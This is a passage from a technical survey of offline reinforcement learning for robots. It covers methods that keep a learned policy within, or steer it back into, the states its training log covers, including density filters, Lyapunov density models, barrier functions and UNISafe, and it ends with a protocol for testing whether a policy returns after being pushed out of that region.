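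Linear models fitted to the running example's log, with a tiny penalty on large weights, would fail this check for the move from 0.5 to 0.8. The inverse model outputs an action of about −0.50, for which the forward model predicts 0.29 instead of 0.8, so StaCQ rejects a state that is one step away. That mistake is harmless because the policy keeps its logged moves. A false acceptance could lead the policy to states outside the data, and it can happen when two models trained on the same log share an error, as CABI's forward and reverse models can.

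Reachability is less clear-cut when transitions are random. If an action leads to a covered state 99 times in 100, a model that averages over outcomes classifies that state as reachable, but taking such an action at every step produces the 1% drift described earlier.

StaCQ trains its policy to move toward the highest-value reachable state in the dataset. The printed loss has the wrong sign on its value term, so minimizing it would favor low-value states. Across nine locomotion datasets, StaCQ scored a total of 813.4, compared with 692.6 for IQL and 677.4 for TD3+BC. On AntMaze, it scored 309.6, compared with 378.0 for IQL. These scores measure return, so they don't show whether StaCQ's policies stayed in covered states.

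### Matching a mediocre log

In the SCAS paper, Mao and colleagues object that SDC and OSR treat good and poor states alike as long as the data covers them. The same objection applies to matching the log's whole distribution, which would reproduce the log's average quality. In DICE methods, α determines how far the policy can depart from that average.

Suppose the behavior policy took a common route in 90% of episodes, for a reward of 1 per step, and a better route in 10%, for 1.5 per step. Under the chi-squared divergence, the best share for the better route is 0.1 + 0.045/α, up to a maximum of 1:

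| α | Time on the better route |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 100% |

The policy cannot spend time on a route missing from the log as long as α is positive, however small. A practitioner can therefore lower α to move the policy away from the log's average without letting it leave the data. But at α = 0.05, the policy depends on a tenth of the log, and an error of 0.05 in an advantage changes the ratio by 1.

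If the divergence were total variation instead of chi-squared, a policy would improve its objective by leaving the states the data covers whenever the expected reward outside exceeded the reward inside by more than α per step.

*COptiDICE* (Lee et al., 2022) adds an upper limit on costs to the same approach. If the log records which states were dangerous, this limit can keep the policy away from those states even though the data covers them.

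### When a disturbance pushes the policy out

Density ratios are defined only at states that appear in the log. In the running example, d_D is zero at s = 2, so the ratio is undefined there. OptiDICE and O-DICE train their policies only at logged states, and in Hepburn and colleagues' theory the episode ends when the agent reaches an uncovered state. If a push moves the agent to s = 2, all these policies therefore have to extrapolate.

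Under this objective, as under MOReL's pessimistic process, the example's three policies score the same as long as nothing pushes the robot outside the data, because they differ only there. The transition probabilities T in the flow equation could account for pushes, but a method that has only the log can learn only about the pushes it recorded. If the log also shows how the robot got back, the data cover the states it was pushed into, and the policy can learn from them.

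An experiment with O-DICE suggests how a value function might steer an agent back to the data. Mao, Xu and colleagues trained the value function on a 30-by-30 grid, using a log that covered only part of it. With O-DICE's update, uncovered cells had much lower values than covered ones, so an agent just outside the data that always moved to the highest-valued neighboring cell would tend to step back in. Without the update's backward gradient, the values were similar, and the researchers note that an agent that left the data could hardly come back.

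O-DICE trains its robot policy by weighted imitation of logged actions and does not use V at deployment. Using V to choose actions would require a dynamics model to predict where each action leads, and both the model and V would have to extrapolate.

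## Guaranteeing that a policy can stay within covered states

Most of the methods so far shape the policy during training but don't check its actions after deployment. An action filter does, but checking only the next state is not enough, because even a well-covered state can lead out of the data whatever the agent does. For example, a log of test drives may hold thousands of states in which the car is going too fast for the next bend. If the recording always stopped before the car left the road, the data covers these states, but no braking or steering will keep the car within covered states.

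### Control-invariant sets

A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the agent in the set forever. A policy can still choose actions that leave the set, but a filter can prevent this because every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the agent there.

In the running example, the next state is 1.2s + a. Suppose that actions are limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, and that a new log of many one-step trials covers every state between −1 and 1 with every allowed action. At a positive state, the strongest braking action is a = −0.1, which stops the state from growing only if 1.2s − 0.1 ≤ s, or s ≤ 0.5. By symmetry, the agent can stay in the covered range indefinitely only if it starts between −0.5 and 0.5. From 0.6, full braking gives 0.62, 0.64, 0.67, 0.71, 0.75, 0.80, 0.86, 0.93 and 1.02, so the state leaves the covered range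 after nine steps.

A plain density check would have accepted the state 0.6, because the log covers it as densely as it covers 0. The limit is always five times the largest action. With actions of up to 0.7, the limit was 3.5, far outside the range of the data. A weaker motor brings the limit inside that range.

Checking the density several steps ahead catches states that soon lead out of the covered region, but misses those that take longer to leave. A nine-step check rejects 0.6 but accepts 0.51, which leads out of the region after 22 steps.

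### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, fold the whole future into one number. For a first state s₀ and action a₀, they define

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ),

where P is the density of the log over state-action pairs. Since −log P is high where data is sparse, the inner maximum picks out the sparsest point of the trajectory, and the outer minimum chooses the later actions that make this point as dense as possible. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to show that a controller can always keep some measure of deviation from rising.

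Nobody has to search over endless action sequences, because repeated backups give the same result:

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }.

This backup takes the lower of two densities, the current one and the highest one the agent can maintain from the next state s′ onward, whereas a critic's target is a sum. G starts as −log P, and after k rounds it accounts for k future steps. In the running example, the largest accepted state shrinks from 1 to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.79 in the first three rounds. It is still 0.62 after eight rounds and drops to 0.597 in the ninth, which excludes 0.6. With more rounds it approaches 0.5. Stopping early therefore makes the filter too permissive.

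The filter restricts a controller to actions with G(s, a) ≤ −log c, where c is a chosen density threshold. At s = 0.4 the next state is 0.48 + a, so the filter allows actions up to 0.02. A density check would also allow 0.1, which leads to 0.58, past the point of no return. At s = 0.5 the filter allows only −0.1, while between −0.33 and 0.33 it allows every action.

Kang and colleagues learn G from the log alone. A normalizing flow estimates P, one network learns G in place of a critic, and another learns a policy that minimizes G. The targets use logged next states, so this step needs no dynamics model. They also add CQL's penalty with its sign reversed, because underestimating G for an unlogged action is the dangerous mistake here.

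G constrains a planner. At each step, the planner samples random actions, predicts their results with a learned dynamics model, and executes the highest-reward action that satisfies the constraint. If no sampled action does, the policy that minimizes G takes over.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to any function G that meets two conditions for every state-action pair:

- G(s, a) is at least −log P(s, a).
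- Some action a′ at the next state has G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).

If G(s, a) ≤ −log c, the agent can keep the density at c or above forever. By the second condition, some next action also has G no higher than −log c, and the same argument applies at every later step. By the first condition, every state-action pair along the way has a density of at least c.

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, and its conditions must hold for the true density and dynamics. The guarantee also requires an allowed action at the starting state, and some covered states have none. Kang and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional system that spirals outward, where even the best policy leaves the data when it starts from one of the covered states.

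Random disturbances would shrink the set. If the wind in the running example could add up to 0.05 to the state at each step, the agent could hold only states up to 0.25. An error in the dynamics can do more harm. If the filter used 1.1 instead of 1.2, it would compute a limit of 1 instead of 0.5 and accept every covered state.

For a learned G, Kang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Let δ be the largest error in the estimate of log P, and let ε be the largest average error that the network makes when it fits one round of the backup. (Errors in learning what each action leads to are part of ε.) R is the largest factor by which the density can rise between a starting pair and any later pair on a trajectory. With a discount factor γ below 1 in the backup, and after enough rounds, an allowed first action leaves open a sequence of actions with

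log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · [log c − R · ε · e^δ / (c(1 − γ))] − δ.

The threshold c appears in the denominator because ε is an average over the log, so a rare pair can have a large error without affecting the average much.

Even without learning error, this bound weakens quickly. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed density is about 0.000003 after 100 steps and practically zero after 500. With R = 10 and ε = 0.001, the error term alone is 100, so the guaranteed density is below 10⁻⁴⁰ from the start. The result also covers only problems with discrete probabilities. For continuous densities, the paper limits the size of the region where G may be badly wrong.

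Without discounting, the bound need not worsen over time if the system soon reaches states where G and −log P nearly agree. With or without discounting, a suitable sequence of actions exists, but the learned policy may not find it.

G is also a poor guide back to the data. In a sparse state, the current density is often the lowest on the whole trajectory, so later states don't affect the maximum. An action that returns to dense states then gets the same G as one that stays equally far out. The method is therefore built to prevent departures from the data, and an agent pushed outside may get no signal to return.

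### Results in simulation

Kang and colleagues tested the planner with their Lyapunov constraint, with a density constraint, with a limit on ensemble variance, and with no constraint. The tasks were to move a one-legged hopper to a target position, land a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and keep a simulated patient's blood glucose near 140. The logs held 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. When each method used its best threshold, the planner earned the highest reward with the Lyapunov constraint on all three tasks, over five training runs per task. It rarely succeeded without a constraint. The paper reports the scores only in plots.

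The hopper fell over with the loosest threshold, reached its target with a middle one, and stood still with the strictest. Standing still kept it in states the data covered but did not accomplish the task.

The comparison is weakened by the planner looking only one step ahead in every task, which left the density constraint in its most shortsighted form. The result shows that accounting for the future beats ignoring it, but a density check over 10 or 20 steps might have closed much of the gap. In theory, such a check can still fail. Kang and colleagues construct a line of positions on which, for any planning horizon, a reward for moving right draws the planner toward a sparsely covered end. After the planner's first step, the log contains no action that leads back.

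For the hopper and the spacecraft, the researchers manually assigned a low density to states where an episode had ended early, such as falls. They then used the rate of such failures to measure how often a policy left its data. The density constraint used the flow's output directly and apparently did not have these labels, so part of the advantage may come from marking the failures by hand. All the experiments ran in simulation.

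### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

A control barrier function reaches the same goal by limiting how fast the agent may approach the edge of a set. It is a function B(x) of the state x that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In a simple form, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −κB(x),

where κ is a positive constant. Near the edge B is close to zero, so it may barely decrease.

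In the running example, B(s) = 0.5 − |s| works. A version for discrete steps could require B to keep at least half its value at each step. At s = 0.4, B is 0.1, so it must be at least 0.05 at the next step. The next state can then be at most 0.45, so the filter would replace a proposed action of 0.1 with −0.03, whereas the Lyapunov constraint would have allowed 0.02.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn such a function from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts how the code changes. Three penalties then train B:

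- B should be positive at logged states.
- B should be negative at artificial states, which the model generates by taking an unlikely action for one step from a logged state.
- The logged actions should satisfy the condition on dB/dt.

The first two penalties conflict when an unlikely action leads to another covered state. The method also assumes that failure is avoidable from every state in the log. The running example's log breaks this assumption, since training would make B positive at 0.6.

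They tested the filter on a robot that drives toward a goal in a room with an obstacle, and on a car whose controller always goes straight ahead in a corridor with four bends. The logs contained no collisions, so they used the share of time in collision, or outside the room, as a sign of departure from the data:

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
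| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Ensemble variance, best threshold | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The barrier function also changed the controller's actions less than the strict density filter did. The summed squared differences were 109 for the barrier function and 189 for the filter in the room, and 278 and 751 in the corridor. The comparison somewhat favors the barrier function, because the density and variance filters kept the original action whenever none of 200 random candidates passed.

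The car is a better test of looking ahead than the robot in the room. The robot sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, so it can stay at any covered position. A moving car cannot stop at once, and its log contained only 450 short trajectories.

Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no guarantee, because training enforces the conditions only at a finite number of points. They tested it only in simulation. A true barrier function could also return a system to the covered states, since the condition requires B to rise wherever it is negative. But this filter learns the condition only at logged states, and the dynamics may make a return impossible. In the running example, full braking at 0.55 leads to 0.56, so no allowed action can raise B.

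### Filtering imagined futures

Filters that work on latent states depend on a learned model of the world, whose errors can hide danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain region. When they used the model to simulate driving into that region, it predicted a jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a familiarity check on the predicted state would not have detected a problem.

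Their filter, UNISafe, therefore scores the transition instead of the state it leads to. Several networks predict the next latent state, each as a Gaussian, and the uncertainty u measures how much these distributions differ. The measure leaves out the randomness that each network attributes to the environment. Every latent state z then gets a margin

m(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }.

The first term comes from a classifier trained on labeled failures and is negative in a failure. The second is negative when the transition into z was more uncertain than a threshold ε, which Seo and colleagues set with held-out trajectories. UNISafe learns the worst margin the agent can guarantee:

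V(z, u) = min{ m(z, u), max over a of V(z′, u′) }.

This is Kang and colleagues' backup with the max and min swapped and a safety margin in place of the negative log density. A negative V means the agent can no longer avoid failures or uncertain transitions. At deployment, the filter allows an action if V at the predicted next state is high enough and otherwise substitutes the action that maximizes V.

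In a test where the log contained no failures, UNISafe's value function separated safe from unsafe car states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A version that used only the density of latent states reached 0.77, and adding the action raised this to 0.92.

A harder task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 simulated starts, the outcomes were:

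| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Accounting for uncertainty reduced failures by a third compared with a filter for known failures. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but intervened so much that more than a quarter of the attempts were left unfinished.

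Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. Their statistical guarantee is only that the uncertainty threshold rarely flags familiar transitions by mistake. The filter as a whole has no such guarantee, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe state covered by the data and that there are no unknown disturbances.

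UNISafe is designed to keep a robot from leaving covered states and doesn't plan a return. If even the substitute action is too uncertain, an extended version stops the robot and calls for a person. It did so when the camera images differed greatly from the training data, but not when only a block's color changed.

### Steering back after a departure

In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) try to bring the robot back to states its training data covers. Their base policy is a diffusion policy trained on expert demonstrations. At each decision, the method measures the squared distance from the current latent state to the nearest one in the demonstrations. If the distance is below a threshold, the robot executes the base policy's actions unchanged. Otherwise, a dynamics model predicts where the candidate actions would lead, and the method uses the gradient of the predicted distance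 to shift them toward the demonstrations during the last denoising steps.

The dynamics model has to be accurate in the states the robot strays into, so Sun and Song trained it on demonstrations and on runs of half-trained versions of the policy. These runs need no labels or human corrections, but they do require acting in the environment, so the method is not strictly offline. It may be unsuitable where a half-trained policy could break something.

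On five simulated manipulation benchmarks, the success rates were:

| Task | Base policy | Retrained with successful runs | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because retraining also uses the extra runs. Steering scored 0 to 10 points higher than retraining. Sun and Song also tested the method on a real robot, which arranged cups and assembled a belt drive, and report that it made the policy more robust.

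The method does not compute a control-invariant set, despite its name. It starts to steer only when the current state is too far from the demonstrations, and it predicts only as far as its dynamics model's fixed horizon. In the running example, steering would begin at about 1.02, where full braking leads to 1.12. The method needs either experts who avoided states like this, where it is too late to recover, or a task in which the robot can back up after a mistake, as an arm pushing an object across a table usually can.

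## Recovery where the dynamics model is least accurate

SDC and SCAS use a learned dynamics model to correct the policy at states near or beyond the edge of the data, where the model has the fewest training examples. They train that model only on logged data, while Latent Policy Barrier also trains its model on extra robot runs.

Logs from working systems often cover a narrow range of states and actions. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a paper on data center control, notes that routine rule-based control produces such logs and that a model's error can be large outside that range. Training a policy also changes which errors matter. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026), which studies learned models of tokamaks (devices that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research), points out that after training, the model and the policy jointly determine which states and actions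 occur. A model that predicts logged trajectories accurately may therefore still be unreliable for training a policy.

### How much error recovery can tolerate

Suppose that in the running example the policy uses the action −1.2s, which the model predicts will take the state to zero in one step. Inside the data, this is correct. Outside it, the true effect of an action is b times what the model assumes, perhaps because the wheels slip there. Then

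next state = 1.2s + b · (−1.2s) = 1.2(1 − b)s.

The state shrinks only if 1.2 · |1 − b| is less than 1, so b must lie between 1/6 and 11/6. If actions have twice the expected effect (b = 2), the state overshoots zero and ends up farther from it than it started. At b = 0.5, a state that starts at 2 moves to 1.2 and then to 0.72, returning to the data in two steps. The return is slower near either limit, taking 17 steps at b = 0.2 or b = 1.8.

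Less stable systems tolerate less error. If the state grows by a factor g when the action is zero, and the policy uses −gs, then b must satisfy |1 − b| < 1/g:

| Growth per step, g | Smallest b | Largest b | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |

A gentler policy changes this range but not the ratio in the last column. With the action −ks, the state shrinks if b lies between (g − 1)/k and (g + 1)/k, so the upper limit is (g + 1)/(g − 1) times the lower one for every k.

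Limits on the actions reduce the tolerance further. If actions can't exceed 0.7 in size, the policy can't recover from states beyond 3.5b, instead of 3.5. At b = 0.5 this limit is 1.75, so a state pushed to 2 cannot return, although 0.5 is well inside the range above. A constant error does less harm. If every next state is 0.3 higher than predicted, the policy lands at 0.3 instead of zero and stays there, inside the data.

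A model that fits the log perfectly can still have an intolerable error. The linear model fitted to this log earlier, about 0.34s − 0.23a, predicts that the action 1.43s takes the state to zero. In the true system, that action multiplies the state by 2.63 at every step.

### Predicting one step from nearby states

SDC and SCAS predict only one step ahead, from states close to the logged data, and their developers justify using a learned model by citing the accuracy of one-step predictions. Mao and colleagues also contrast SCAS with methods that train a policy on trajectories generated by the model and so depend heavily on its quality. SCAS uses its model only to work out how the policy's action should change.

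But this use requires the model to predict correctly how the next state changes when the action changes. At state 1.001 with action −0.7, the fitted linear model's prediction is off by less than 0.001, but its slope in the action has the wrong sign. Looking only one step ahead and staying close to the data do not correct this error.

Keeping perturbed states close to the data also limits the deviations the policy can train on. SCAS adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each state coordinate. Mao and colleagues first normalize each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, except in the large AntMaze datasets. In HalfCheetah's 17 dimensions, the noise then moves a state by about 0.003 × √17, or 0.012. Two randomly chosen logged states are typically about 5.8 apart, nearly 500 times as far. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many perturbed states almost coincide with the originals,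 and use this to explain why the correction term also restrains the policy at covered states.

If the logged states in the running example were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same noise would move a state by about 0.002. The policy would train on states only as far out as about 1.002, and its behavior at 2 would depend on how its network extrapolates. Small noise therefore keeps the model's predictions more trustworthy, but the policy must generalize to recover from states far from the data.

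### Varying the size of the noise

On the navigation map, Zhang and colleagues found that SDC needs noise of intermediate size. When the noise was too small, the policy never trained on unfamiliar states and failed to complete the task. Performance also dropped when the noise was too large, because the recovery target was too far from the predicted next state to guide the policy. The test episodes on this map began up to 0.1 above the highest logged start, so the policy probably needed training at about that distance.

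Mao and colleagues varied the standard deviation of SCAS's noise on four AntMaze tasks. Values of 0.001 and 0.01 worked best. Performance was worse without noise, and it dropped sharply on all four tasks at a value of 1, which they attribute to a heavily corrupted training signal. They say a policy trained without noise can still avoid leaving the data but corrects departures less reliably. However, small noise can also help by smoothing a network's output, which may be how cloning on noisy states achieved most of OSR's gain.

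Neither experiment shows that model error limits the size of the noise. Suppose the noise in the running example moves the state from 1 to 2, while the target remains 0.5. If actions can't exceed 0.7, the lowest next state the policy can reach is 1.7, so the target is out of reach even with a perfect model. Repeating these experiments with the simulator's true dynamics would separate the effect of model error from that of action limits. If recovery from large noise still failed, a better model would not help.

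### Training with a worse model

Mao and colleagues also tested how SCAS depends on its dynamics model. They saved copies of the model at different points in its training and trained a policy with each. Policies trained with later copies earned higher returns, until returns leveled off at a high value.

The error reported for each copy of the dynamics model is its training loss, which covers only logged transitions. A model early in its training is inaccurate everywhere, so the result shows that SCAS needs a model that fits the log, but it doesn't show how accurate the model must be outside the log. The plateau could mean that the remaining errors outside the data did no harm, or that further training on the log stopped reducing them. The benchmark episodes may also have required little recovery.

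*Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a similar test of DOSER, a method that uses a dynamics model to judge unlogged actions. Replacing a model trained for 100,000 steps with copies saved after 10,000 or 20,000 steps consistently made the policy worse on two HalfCheetah datasets. On the medium-replay dataset, a policy trained with a poor model could do worse than one trained without a model. Any comparison should therefore include a version without the model.

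A more relevant test needs only the log. One can remove the most extreme logged states, such as the fastest tenth of a robot's movements, train the model on the rest, and measure its error on the removed data. If that data contains different actions in similar states, the test also shows whether the model correctly predicts how changing the action changes the next state. It still measures error only in states that the behavior policy reached.

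### Failure with perfect dynamics

It is tempting to blame model error whenever a model-based method fails. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping the rest of the training procedure. For MOBILE, the method that penalizes uncertainty in a forward model, the scores should have risen. On two of three robots, they collapsed. These are averages over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, with RAVL, Sims and colleagues' own method, for comparison:

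| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Under the true dynamics, model uncertainty is zero, so the penalty is too. Methods that differ from MOBILE only in their penalty, such as MOPO, then become the same procedure, so the collapse applies to them too.

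The short rollouts cause this. These methods simulate only k steps from a logged state, often one or five on these tasks, to keep model errors from building up. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it in exactly k steps from a logged state, but no policy can reach it sooner. Such a state appears in the training data as a next state s′ but never as a starting state s, so the critic's targets use the state's value but no update corrects it.

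In the running example, suppose actions can't exceed 0.7 and rollouts last two steps. A rollout that starts at 1 can reach 1.9 after one step and 2.98 after two. All states between 1.9 and 2.98 are edge-of-reach. If the critic overestimates the value of 2.5, the policy learns to head there, and no rollout continues from 2.5 to correct the estimate. The error also spreads backward almost undiminished. An error of ε at the end of a five-step rollout adds 0.99⁴ε, or about 0.96ε, to the value estimate four steps earlier.

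Sims and colleagues checked this mechanism on a two-dimensional map where the next state is the current state plus the action. Rollouts lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states during training, the policy learned the task.

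They also looked for signs of model error on D4RL. With a learned model and no penalty, the critic's estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. Errors in predicted reward could explain this only if the model predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but its predictions averaged between 2 and 5, no higher than the true rewards.

RAVL leaves out the uncertainty penalty. It trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in each target. The critics disagree most at states whose values they never update, so the lowest estimate there tends to be cautious. Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true dynamics, while MOBILE's penalty weight no longer had any effect. That gave RAVL an advantage, but probably not enough to explain a drop from 97.6 to 7.6.

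These results weaken the common inference that model errors were the problem whenever an uncertainty penalty improves a policy, because the penalty may also have discouraged the policy from seeking edge-of-reach states. MOPO's penalty overlaps only partly with the disagreement among RAVL's critics, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

But the results do not show that models are accurate enough for recovery. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. Their rollouts were also short and started from logged states. SDC and SCAS train their critics on logged transitions, without imagined next states, so truncated rollouts can't cause their failures. An inaccurate model remains a plausible explanation.

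ROMI's reverse rollouts also avoid the problem. The state farthest from the data appears only as a starting state, and every imagined next state is also the start of another transition. This may explain some of ROMI's advantage over forward rollouts. Wang and colleagues attributed that advantage to obstacles missing from the log.

### Measuring error outside the data

Recent work measures this kind of error more directly in robot world models, which are dynamics models that typically predict future camera images from an initial image and a sequence of actions. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such predictions with what happened when a real robot executed the same actions. In one case, the model's video showed the robot grasping a piece of fruit that the real robot failed to grasp. Training a policy in that model would reward the failed movement. The survey *World Model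 for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that convincing predictions can violate the dynamics in ways that make control fail, and calls for models that respond reliably when the action changes.

*AnyGoal* (2026) proposes a test in which models train only on a base dataset, then predict base trajectories and trajectories toward shifted goals. The difference in error between the two shows how well a model handles new combinations of states and actions. The test covers horizons of 5 and 25 steps. It also measures whether a planner succeeds with the model, since a low average error can hide a small mistake that determines whether the task succeeds.

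*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports the most useful result for recovery. After training on a wider range of actions, six baseline models trained on expert demonstrations made smaller errors on both actions chosen by policies and actions sampled from everything the robot could feasibly do. Errors on unfamiliar actions therefore depend heavily on the training data as well as the model's design. These models predict images, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to models like SCAS's, which predict joint angles and velocities.

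Changing how a model learns from the same log can also help. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), adaptive weighting during model training lowered prediction error at several rollout lengths on the medium-replay datasets of HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the policies improved. Because both the model and its policy changed, the lower error could partly reflect different rollouts.

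### Ensembles, physics and new data

SDC uses an ensemble of dynamics models, while SCAS uses a single one. Mao and colleagues expect ensembles or diffusion models to improve SCAS but leave this to future work. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), prediction error outside the data typically correlates strongly with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Where an ensemble's members disagree, a practitioner could reduce the weight of the correction or look for a policy that recovers under all of them.

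Suppose the members of an ensemble estimate the effect of an action in the running example at between 0.5 and 4 times its nominal size. The action −1.2s fails at the upper end, where it multiplies the state by −3.6. The smaller action −0.5s multiplies the state by 0.95 at the lower end and −0.8 at the upper end, so it recovers in every case. One fixed k can work for all members here because the largest effect is 8 times the smallest, within the limit of 11 in the table. If the growth factor were 2, the limit would be 3, and no fixed k would work for all of them. Agreement between members is weaker evidence that they are accurate than disagreement is that they are not, because members can share an error, as CABI's two models can.

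Known physics can determine parts of the dynamics that the log does not. If an engineer knows that the action in the running example adds directly to the state, only the true model remains among the many linear models that fit the log. More realistically, a model could use a robot's known masses and joint lengths and learn only the remaining forces, such as friction. *From Forecasting to Feedback* notes that policies trained in a simulator have run on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland without adaptation. But the assumed physics may also fail outside the data, for example when a wheel that never slipped in the log reaches ice.

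A small amount of new data can do the same job. In the running example, a single step after a push was enough to identify the dynamics. One trial at state 1 with the action −0.2 instead of −0.7 would also be enough, and it would stay within the covered states because the next state is 1.0. When trials are expensive, a simulator can supply the failures that expert demonstrations lack. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) builds a dataset of this kind for robot grasping by varying the gripper's position, rotation and closing time, which produces missed contacts and failed grasps as well as successes.

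If the dynamics change at the edge of the data, someone has to collect transitions just outside it. In the running example with actions limited to 0.7, a trial that starts at 1.1 is recoverable if b is above 0.31. If the first trials show that b is at least 0.6, later ones can start at up to 2.1, provided b doesn't decrease farther from the data.

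## Testing whether a deployed policy returns to its data

Even a policy trained with an accurate dynamics model may fail to return to its data. The direct test is to move the agent outside the data by a known amount and record what it does. Most published evaluations instead measure cumulative reward over ordinary episodes.

### A test protocol

Before training any policy, the tester fixes a familiarity score u(s) and a threshold τ, so that nobody can pick a pair that favors one method. The score should also differ from anything the methods optimize. DASP, for example, trains its policy to reach states that its own density model scores highly, so judging DASP by that model would count states it wrongly scores highly as successes. Distance to the fifth-nearest logged state, with τ set on held-out trajectories, would be more neutral.

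Each test run has four steps:

1. Take a logged state and shift it by a distance δ in a random direction, measuring each coordinate in standard deviations.
2. Discard the shifted state if it is physically impossible, or if u is still at or below τ.
3. Run the policy from there for a fixed number of steps without further interference.
4. Count the run as a return if u stays at or below τ for ten steps in a row.

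The last condition excludes brief visits. A car that skids across the road from one verge to the other would count as covered for a moment if the score used position alone.

The tester records the share of runs that return to the data, how long they take, the largest value of u and the reward earned. Runs that end in a fall count as failures and stay in the statistics. Suppose policy A returns in 90 of 100 runs, after 20 steps on average, and policy B returns only in the 40 easiest, after 8 steps. B has the lower average time over successful runs, but A has the lower median over all runs when failures are counted as infinitely long.

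All policies should start from the same shifted states. Two controls help interpret the results. A policy that outputs zero shows how often the system returns unaided, and a planner with the simulator's true dynamics shows which states it can find a way back from.

In the running example, the next state is 1.2s + a and the data ends at 1. The three policies that agree on the data need these numbers of steps to return:

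| Start | Logged rule continued | Boundary action held | Zero action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Never |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Never |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | Never |
| 4 | 2 | Never | Never |

A test that used only the smallest displacement would rate the first two policies almost equally, so the tester needs several sizes.

With 100 runs at each size, the standard error of the share of runs that return is at most 5 percentage points. It takes about 300 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish one that returns 70% of the time from one that returns 80%. The tester should also repeat training with several random seeds, because more runs of one network do not show how much the result depends on its training.

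### Why return and t-SNE plots are not enough

A policy that scores well on the standard benchmark can still do badly after random actions disturb it. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert task, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 107.8 for the ensemble method RORL and 94.7 for their own method, OSR. After 20 steps of random actions, RORL scored 55.6 and OSR scored 91.7.

Policies trained on narrower logs should enter unfamiliar states more often, but their scores still don't measure how often they leave the data or whether they return to it. For example, Mao and colleagues report total scores of 548.7 for SCAS and 546.5 for MOBILE on NeoRL, a benchmark with logs from more conservative policies.

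Episode return is ambiguous even when the tester pushes the robot. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a 50% drop in average return could mean that the robot fell at the start of half the episodes or halfway through all of them.

Most plots of visited states in this literature use t-SNE, which arranges states on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones lie close together. It adjusts the scale around each point to give every point about the same effective number of neighbors. This evens out differences in density, and a group of states far outside the data may look no farther away than a group just past the edge. Mao and colleagues placed all 200,000 states from the log and three policies on one map, which makes their panels comparable but doesn't restore the distances.

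The plots also don't show when a run visited each state. If 5% of a policy's points lie outside the data, 50 of 1,000 runs may have left immediately and never returned, or every run may have spent 5% of its steps outside. Jiang and colleagues plotted disturbed runs and found fewer outlying states for SDC and OSR than for CQL, but their plots cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Pushing robots with random actions

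To imitate an external force, Jiang and colleagues subjected policies trained on medium-expert logs to 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions. At 20 steps, the policies lost these shares of their undisturbed scores:

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v | RORL |
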